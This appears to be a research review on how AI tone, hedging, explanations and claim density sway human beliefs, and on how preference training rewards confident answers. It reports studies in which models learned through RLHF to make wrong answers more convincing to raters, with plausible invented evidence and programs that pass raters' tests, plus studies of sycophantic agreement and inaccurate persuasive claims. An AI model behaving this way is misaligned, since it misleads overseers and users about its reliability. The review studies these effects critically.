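Longer explanations usually contain more facts and may also sound more confident. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by varying detail and tone independently in a preregistered experiment with 304 Americans. Participants rated a claim from 0 to 100, read an AI response and rated the claim again. Half the claims were factual, and the AI always responded to these correctly. The other half were opinions, which the response either supported or opposed.

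A response with little detail gave one fact and one source, while a detailed one gave at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), which Wu and colleagues call low, medium and high confidence.

| Tone | Average shift towards the AI's position | Responses after which people moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
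| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

Both plain and emphatic responses shifted beliefs more than hedged ones. But only the plain tone made people more likely to change sides, for example from thinking a claim false to thinking it true, roughly doubling the odds compared with hedging. Detail multiplied the odds of changing sides by about 2.4 and added nearly 4 points to the average shift. Detailed answers in a plain tone therefore changed beliefs most. The figures for the effects of detail come from the statistical model, because the averages printed for detailed and brief responses are identical, apparently by mistake.

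In this experiment, leaving out expressions of doubt made a response more persuasive, but adding emphasis did not. This conflicts with the simple form of the confidence heuristic, which implies that a surer source always persuades more. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted "sure" more than "somewhat sure", but the two results are compatible because "somewhat sure" is itself a hedge. Perhaps emphatic words like "undoubtedly" make people suspect that somebody is trying to persuade them.

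The evidence that plain statements persuade better than emphatic ones is weaker than the evidence that hedges reduce persuasion. Wu and colleagues compared each of the other tones only with hedging, and the average shifts for plain and emphatic statements differed by only 2.4 points. However, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) also reports that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

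This matters because language models usually write in the plain tone. Wu and colleagues noticed that their model did so by default. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers were neither hedged nor emphatic, and only 2% were emphatic. A reader who watches for emphatic answers will therefore miss most of the errors.

The experiment can't show whether tone or detail affects people's ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, because every response to a factual claim was correct. Persuasion raised participants' accuracy on these claims from 63% to 80%. The results are a poor guide to sceptical users or long conversations, because 94% of participants reported at least moderate trust in AI and each response was a single message.

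### Overreliance across languages

Hedging conventions differ between languages, so the same phrase may convey different degrees of doubt. Rathi and colleagues had three models answer about 7,500 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and add to each answer a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. They then recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all bilingual in English. Participants saw hard trivia questions with only the start of an AI answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

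Rathi and colleagues multiplied two figures to estimate how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. These are the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
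| Estimated risk (the product) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The risk was much higher for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may make fewer errors. The risk calculation is also accurate only if people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The experiment couldn't test this because participants never saw a complete answer.

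The finding about hedges is likely to hold for longer. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, in keeping with Japanese usage, but the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This may be sensible, since a phrase that speakers use out of politeness is weak evidence of how sure they are. A developer therefore can't make an AI system safe in Japanese just by translating the hedges that work in English.

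### Hedged wording as a remedy

Hedging improves discernment only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In the additive model, a hedge on every answer is a cue with a negative sign, because it lowers belief in all of them. It would protect people from some errors but also make them doubt good answers, as happened when Wu and colleagues hedged correct responses.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's hedges matched its confidence. They kept only the cases from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, readers gave the right answer the higher estimate in 69% of pairs for GPT-3.5, 65% for PaLM 2 and 69% for GPT-4o mini, compared with about 60% for ordinary explanations. This closes between a third and two-thirds of the gap between readers and models.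 Calibration error also fell, from 0.26 to 0.15 for GPT-3.5.

This is a real gain in discernment, but the estimate is probably slightly too high, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the figure for GPT-3.5 was 65% instead of 69%.

Matched wording did not make readers' own answers to the exam questions any more accurate. Readers were better at telling which answers to doubt, but they didn't know the correct ones. Outside the experiment, a reader could use the hedges to decide which answers to look up.

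Hedging may do harm as well as good when an AI system hedges some correct answers and leaves some errors unhedged. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI system hedged when its estimated uncertainty was high, and 69% of the answers it hedged were wrong. Hedging these answers lowered people's acceptance of the wrong ones from 57% to 41%, but it also lowered their acceptance of the correct ones from 87% to 49%. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the answer could be trusted. None of these differences was statistically reliable, so the experiment illustrates the risk but is weak evidence of its size.

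### Displayed confidence scores

A number avoids the vagueness of words, but its usefulness depends on where it comes from. The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used were informative, but asking a model how sure it is can work much less well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, however good their explanations were. Showing such a number would raise trust in right and wrong answers alike.

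Even an informative confidence score may not lead to better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with an older kind of AI system. Confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores. Steyvers and colleagues also found that matched wording made trust better placed but left accuracy unchanged.

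The way an AI system displays uncertainty can also have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking the uncertainty of individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more. A score for the whole answer did not, but it made people less confident in their own answers. Marking uncertainty about relations within the answer also made people less confident in their own answers, and it led them to check the internet less. People may treat a display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking, although it is meant to help them decide what to check.

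### Explanations for one side and for both

An explanation that argues only for an answer could persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

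The last two columns turn the percentages into discernment (d′) and response bias (c, negative for people who lean towards accepting answers).

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
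| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept answers in general. Arguments for both sides barely changed that willingness, but they led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones than they did with no explanation.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People did this better with every kind of explanation than with none, and about as well with the model's full reasoning as with arguments for both sides. Summaries of the reasoning also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when people saw no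 explanation (47%, compared with 44% for one-sided arguments and 41% for two-sided ones).

The groups were also too small to rank the explanations. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the gap between right and wrong answers would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points between two groups to be clearly more than chance, and the largest difference was 15 points. Two-sided explanations are a promising remedy, but they need a much larger test.

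How helpful an explanation feels is a poor guide to its value. Participants rated one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the model's full reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged 56% of the answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. Participants gave these ratings after judging the answers, so they may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

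Giving readers something they can check may help them avoid relying on wrong answers more than giving them another argument. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A reader who can't follow the physics in an answer may still be able to open a source or notice that the explanation contradicts itself.

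## Raters who reward convincing answers

When raters in preference training believe a wrong answer because it is well argued, their mistake can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas a reader who makes the same mistake may mislead only herself.

### From raters' choices to a model's habits

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three steps:

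1. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model stands in for the raters because the third step produces far more answers than people could judge. In the standard form, the scores r predict the raters' choices like this:

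P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The difference between the two scores is therefore the log-odds that raters choose A, the same scale as in the additive model. Suppose being correct adds 1.0 to an answer's score and having no hedges adds 0.6. If a correct but hedged answer competes with a wrong but unhedged one, the difference is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and raters pick the correct answer 60% of the time.

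These raters are right more often than not, yet training on their choices can still make the model worse at expressing doubt. If the model lacks a relevant fact, training it to score well won't supply it, so the model can't gain the 1.0. But it can gain 0.6 on every answer by leaving out the hedge. The model will probably end up about as accurate as before but hardly ever hedge, so readers can't tell from the wording which answers to check.

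Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, raters' approval of it and the reward model's score. Training raises the score, but not necessarily correctness or approval. Developers will notice and fix the problem if a high-scoring answer is obviously bad, but they are much less likely to notice if the answer is wrong and raters approve of it.

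### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Instructions that the raters couldn't see made some answers cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, which they were supposed to check on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These figures leave out answers in which the model refused the request:

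| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and 9% for assertive ones.

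The researchers' figures are rough. They sampled only about 60 answers in each of five styles, and they admit that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive answers that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Other raters gave more assertive answers higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may also sound more assertive. In a separate part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did, so a reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals more than factual errors.

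Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

### Reward models and expressed doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the stage of training at which language models stop expressing doubt. They first gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023. Without special instructions, only about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When the researchers asked the models to say how sure they were, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct.

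The researchers then compared models from different stages of training, examined reward models and the ratings behind them, and concluded that preference training was a major cause. Reward-model scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements expressing certainty ("I'm 100% certain") and −1.86 for those expressing doubt.

Raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like emphasis, since plain statements scored well above emphatic ones. Wu and colleagues similarly found that a plain tone changed readers' minds at least as well as an emphatic one. The raters' preference for plain statements may explain why the models Sadi and colleagues tested gave most of their wrong answers in a plain tone.

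Overconfident wording can do lasting harm. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, an AI system gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players still scored lower in the later rounds, when the system's expressed confidence matched its accuracy again.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

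The same paper describes a repair that reduced this bias in all the reward models. They gave more credit to hedges on wrong answers and became better at recognising correct answers that contained a hedge. They still preferred the direct answer on questions where they could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, so the repair did not make them reward hedging regardless of truth. These results concern the reward models' scores, so they don't show how well a language model trained on those scores would express doubt.

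### Wrong answers that raters approved

Wen and colleagues tested the whole process, from reward model to human judgement. In one task, a language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

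For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

| | Stories, general reward model | Stories, task-specific reward model | Programming |
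|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had picked between the two answers at random.

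Wen and colleagues found that the answers had changed after training, but found no sign that raters had become lazier. Arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and their invented evidence, such as made-up statistics, looked more plausible. Wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters used the full three minutes for stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

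When the researchers instead rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often. This supports their view that the flawed reward caused the problem.

However, the flaws may have been much worse than in ordinary training. In their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and reported that the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Training under these conditions could hardly make the answers more accurate, but it could still make the arguments sound better.

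Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the gain came from the full stories. They found less severe cuts in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete.

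Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. But Chandna and colleagues say those judges had other help. The 2024 paper also doesn't mention the cuts. Its results are good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't track the truth, but poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

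The re-examination leaves an important question open, because it did not repeat the human ratings. Training made the model right more often, but the 28% of answers that were still wrong could have become more convincing. Suppose raters approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would then be:

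before: 0.51 × 0.467 = 24%

after: 0.28 × 0.702 = 20%

Raters would approve slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but each wrong answer would be harder for them to catch. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the second change.

### Answers that agree with the user

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which brief conversations with an agreeable AI system made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but participants still rated the agreeable responses as higher in quality. If raters do the same, preference training will reward agreement.

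The researchers tested how agreement affects learning. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to work it out with GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, the model gave another example. Some participants saw random sequences of even numbers, and 29.5% of them found the rule. With the model's default behaviour, 5.9% did. People's confidence rose about as much with the default model as when the researchers told the model to confirm each guess.

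A perfectly logical person could make the same mistake. Suppose a participant is deciding between "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers", and the numbers run from 2 to 100. The first rule allows 48 sequences and the second allows 125,000. If she thinks the model picks its examples at random from the sequences the true rule allows, seeing 8-10-12 multiplies the odds of the first rule over the second by about 2,600 (125,000 / 48). But if the model chose 8-10-12 to suit her guess, she would have seen it under either rule, so it gives her no evidence about which rule is true.

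The experiment doesn't show that preference training caused the model's behaviour. After 2-4-6, a sequence such as 8-10-12 is an obvious next example even for a system with no tendency to please.

### AI raters

Developers can replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper and don't get tired. Whether repetition sways AI raters as it does human ones seems to depend on the model.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, collected 336,000 ratings from four small language models. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five news feeds of four posts, one of which appeared in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The last three scales help separate an illusory truth effect from mere exposure, a general liking for familiar things. These are the differences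 between the average ratings of repeated and new statements:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The researchers conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect and Qwen a mere exposure effect. GPT-5-nano shows no reliable effect on truth ratings, and Llama shows a mixed pattern. For Gemma and Qwen, five exposures raised truth ratings by about one point. In the experiment by Henderson, Simons and Barr, a single exposure raised people's ratings by 0.68 on a scale of the same length.

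The label for Gemma is uncertain. When the researchers estimated the effect for a statement that would get a neutral rating when new, one of their two analyses found that repetition raised Gemma's importance rating about as much as its truth rating (0.88 and 0.87). Some of the difference in the table may therefore depend on how highly each model initially rated the statements.

The large number of ratings also makes the results look more precise than they are, because the models gave almost identical answers when the researchers repeated a run. All the ratings are of the same 100 statements, and the other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

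Bouleimen and colleagues reused the statements from an experiment by Griffin and colleagues (2023) with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. In that experiment, repetition raised truth ratings but had no significant effect on the other three scales. The newer results show that this pattern doesn't hold for language models in general. They are weaker evidence about AI raters, because a model playing a social media user may imitate human habits that it wouldn't show when judging answers.

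The order of the answers is a more immediate problem for AI raters. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three larger models choose between pairs of options and then swapped the order. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Prompts meant to reduce the bias made almost no difference. Directly altering the models' internal activity reduced biased responses by 26% to 32% across several kinds of bias, though in some cases it made Qwen much worse at other tasks.

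A simpler way to deal with order effects when collecting AI ratings is to show every pair in both orders and discard choices that change with the order. This wouldn't remove a preference for confident wording, because the wording is the same in either order. Neither experiment tested an AI judge with a confident but wrong debater. *One Bias After Another* comes closer, because it found that reward models gave higher scores to unhedged wrong answers, but those models weren't shown an opposing argument.

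### Safeguards for collecting ratings

Someone who collects ratings can try to measure how much raters respond to style and then subtract it. One way is to fit a model to many comparisons:

log-odds of preferring A = difference in quality + b × difference in length + c × difference in hedging

Here b and c measure how much raters respond to length and hedging when quality is equal. An answer may be longer because it is more complete, though, so subtracting the effect of length could remove real merit. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, but this doesn't show how much of the preference was justified.

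It is safer to show raters two versions of the same answer that differ only in tone, since any preference between them must come from the tone. The versions need careful checking, because an instruction to change the tone can change much else. When Hosking and colleagues asked for a cautious tone, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%.

Raters could also judge whether an answer is true before reading the argument for it. The main support for this comes from the repetition experiments, where rating truth early helped people use what they already knew. Hosking and colleagues tested a similar approach by having some raters complete a checklist of errors before giving an overall score. These raters' overall scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than those of raters without a checklist. The raters' wish to be consistent may explain part of this difference, and a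 checklist can't help with errors that raters fail to spot.

Having raters judge an answer again after a day or more might reduce the influence of a fresh impression, since the repetition effect on trivia faded quickly in the experiment by Henderson, Simons and Barr. But seeing the answer again would also make it more familiar, so it would help to compare the second ratings with ratings from people seeing it for the first time.

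Including items with known answers has the strongest direct support as a way to detect the problem. Wen and colleagues used such items to see that approval had risen without a matching rise in accuracy. A developer could do the same at each stage of training by measuring what share of wrong answers raters approve. If raters approve 47% of wrong answers, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 wrong answers, small enough to reveal a rise to 70%, but about 22 points with only 20.

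Items used to test raters must be as hard as the real ones. Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question as an attention check, and raters scored these lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time. The crowdworkers in their study still missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, so passing an easy check is weak evidence that a rater can spot a convincing mistake.

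Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained raters with an incentive to be accurate would do better. That may help, but Wen and colleagues already paid the people who judged answers about stories $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Those raters still approved most of the wrong answers the model gave after training. Raters who can't find an error in the time they have may need more time or better tools, such as a search function for the story or a set of harder tests for the program.

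## AI persuaders with many claims and repeated conversations

In a conversation, an AI system can answer each doubt a person raises with new facts, return to the subject another day, and do the same with thousands of other people. Human campaigners also rely on many claims and repeated contact, but they run out of facts, time and money much sooner.

### The number of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes AI systems persuasive about politics, with 76,977 participants in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

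Each model followed one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or give facts and evidence. Models told to give facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points out of 100 towards the model's position. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and those told to appeal to moral values moved them less. Tailoring the conversation to the individual never added more than one point.

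The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87). On average, an instruction that produced one more claim per conversation also produced 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The instructions changed other things besides the number of claims, so this doesn't prove that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion.

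An automated fact-check rated 81% of all the claims accurate. But in the most persuasive models, accuracy fell under the instruction that persuaded best:

| Model | Claims rated accurate, other instructions | Claims rated accurate, facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

When GPT-4o was told to give facts, a smaller share of its claims were accurate, but the number of accurate claims rose. It made more than 25 claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 otherwise. Roughly 15 were accurate and 10 inaccurate, compared with at most 8 and 2. That is about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

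The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, not the reason for the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

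Persuasion of this kind is also possible with a small model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices. At each turn, this second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the open models, picking replies this way also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points.

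### AI systems held to human speed

If AI systems persuade by making many claims, they should lose their advantage when they have to write as briefly and slowly as people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, as part of four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. Three of the experiments were about UK policy. The human persuaders included online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Newer AI systems, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive on average than each of these groups.

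After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. In the second experiment, the researchers also limited some of the AI conversations to the debaters' usual length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with the unlimited AI |
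|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

Coaching did not reliably make the debaters more persuasive, but the limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness to their level (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, so persuasion fell by about 0.17 points per claim removed, less than the 0.30 in the 2025 experiments. Additional claims probably have diminishing returns, since the AI moved people nearly 10 points with about 12 claims and only about 4 more with another 25.

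However, the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies that they made between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or made up for having fewer in other ways.

The limits also affected more than the number of claims. Participants enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood by the limited AI, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as much. Slower, shorter messages may also have given them more time to think of objections. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

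Confident wording does not seem to explain why AI systems were more persuasive than humans. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also fewer hedges, which amounts to the plain tone that worked well in single answers. Their advantage did not shrink when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these differences in wording.

The fourth experiment showed that AI systems can also change what people do. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

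### More evidence or another cue

A listener who hears more claims may have more reasons to change her mind, or she may just be impressed by how many there are. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) provide the best evidence that content matters. They asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI system that argued against it, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants.

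The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In that version it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the others. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did instructing the AI to inform rather than persuade.

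In another version, the AI kept its replies short, which halved the number of words and cut the claims from 26 to 18 per conversation. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as in the standard version. If each lost claim had reduced persuasion by as much as in the UK experiments, the effect should have shrunk by about 1.5 to 2.6 points. Instead, after adjusting for initial belief, the effect was an estimated 2.7 points larger, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. This is modest evidence that the relevance of claims matters more than their number.

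But relevant claims can be false. *Just the Facts* did not test an AI system that argued for a false belief. In the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a model that argued for conspiracy theories, most of them false, changed people's beliefs about as much as one that argued against them.

The UK experiments from 2026 also suggest that listeners can't tell which claims are true. Participants were only slightly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. These are correlations, and errors in the automated fact-check could hide a real difference.

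Most plausibly, people judge what a claim would show if it were true, and seldom find out whether it is. Claim density can therefore persuade someone who can't check the claims, whether or not they are true, even though she is thinking about their content. Unlike bright print or a rhyme, the claims give her reasons, but those reasons may be false or one-sided.

People may give long lists of facts so much weight because producing one used to be difficult. Suppose a human advocate can find a dozen relevant facts 60% of the time when her case is sound and 20% of the time when it isn't. A listener who starts out undecided should then believe an advocate who manages it with a probability of:

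0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%

Now suppose an AI system can produce a dozen plausible claims 98% of the time for a sound case and 95% of the time for an unsound one:

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) = 51%

She can now learn almost nothing from the list about which side is right. If she keeps giving it as much weight as before, she makes the same mistake as someone who still trusts familiar claims after hearing many false ones.

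People can also change their minds without hearing any factual claims, at least about matters that are new to them. In an experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about an invented city's flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts using only opinions. Most people who had approved the budget then rejected it, whether or not the assistant was warm or tailored its explanations to them. Every version of the assistant opposed the experts and encouraged participants to think again, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds if they had only been asked to reconsider.

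### Assistants with a record of errors

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who use the same assistant repeatedly learn how far to trust it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic or facts. They got only about half of the 30 right.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants received feedback (the correct answer) after each conversation.

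The first three experiments used psychology students and GPT-4.5. In the first two, with 123 and 128 students, the final question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, in which 203 students had conversations, the final question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant therefore argued for a wrong answer on that question, even if it had been right every time until then.

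| Final question | Feedback | Adopted the assistant's answer after four right answers | Adopted it after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that students preferred the unreliable assistant. Jones and colleagues also estimate that about 40% of the unsure students, but only about 3% of the sure ones, would have switched answers by chance, so not every switch is a sign of persuasion.

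Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and falls when people see errors. This conclusion fits the first two experiments better than the third, where feedback also seems to have increased reliance on the assistant with the good record, from 38% to 67%. Students who received this feedback had good reason to trust the assistant, and most of them then gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback on past answers protects people from an assistant that is usually wrong, but it can also make them more likely to believe a reliable assistant the one time it misleads them.

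In the second experiment, students without feedback had some idea that the unreliable assistant made more errors. On a seven-point scale for how often each assistant was wrong, they gave the unreliable one 4.0 and the reliable one 3.0, but they followed both equally often. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Students could not do this in the first four conversations, because every assistant agreed with them exactly half the time.

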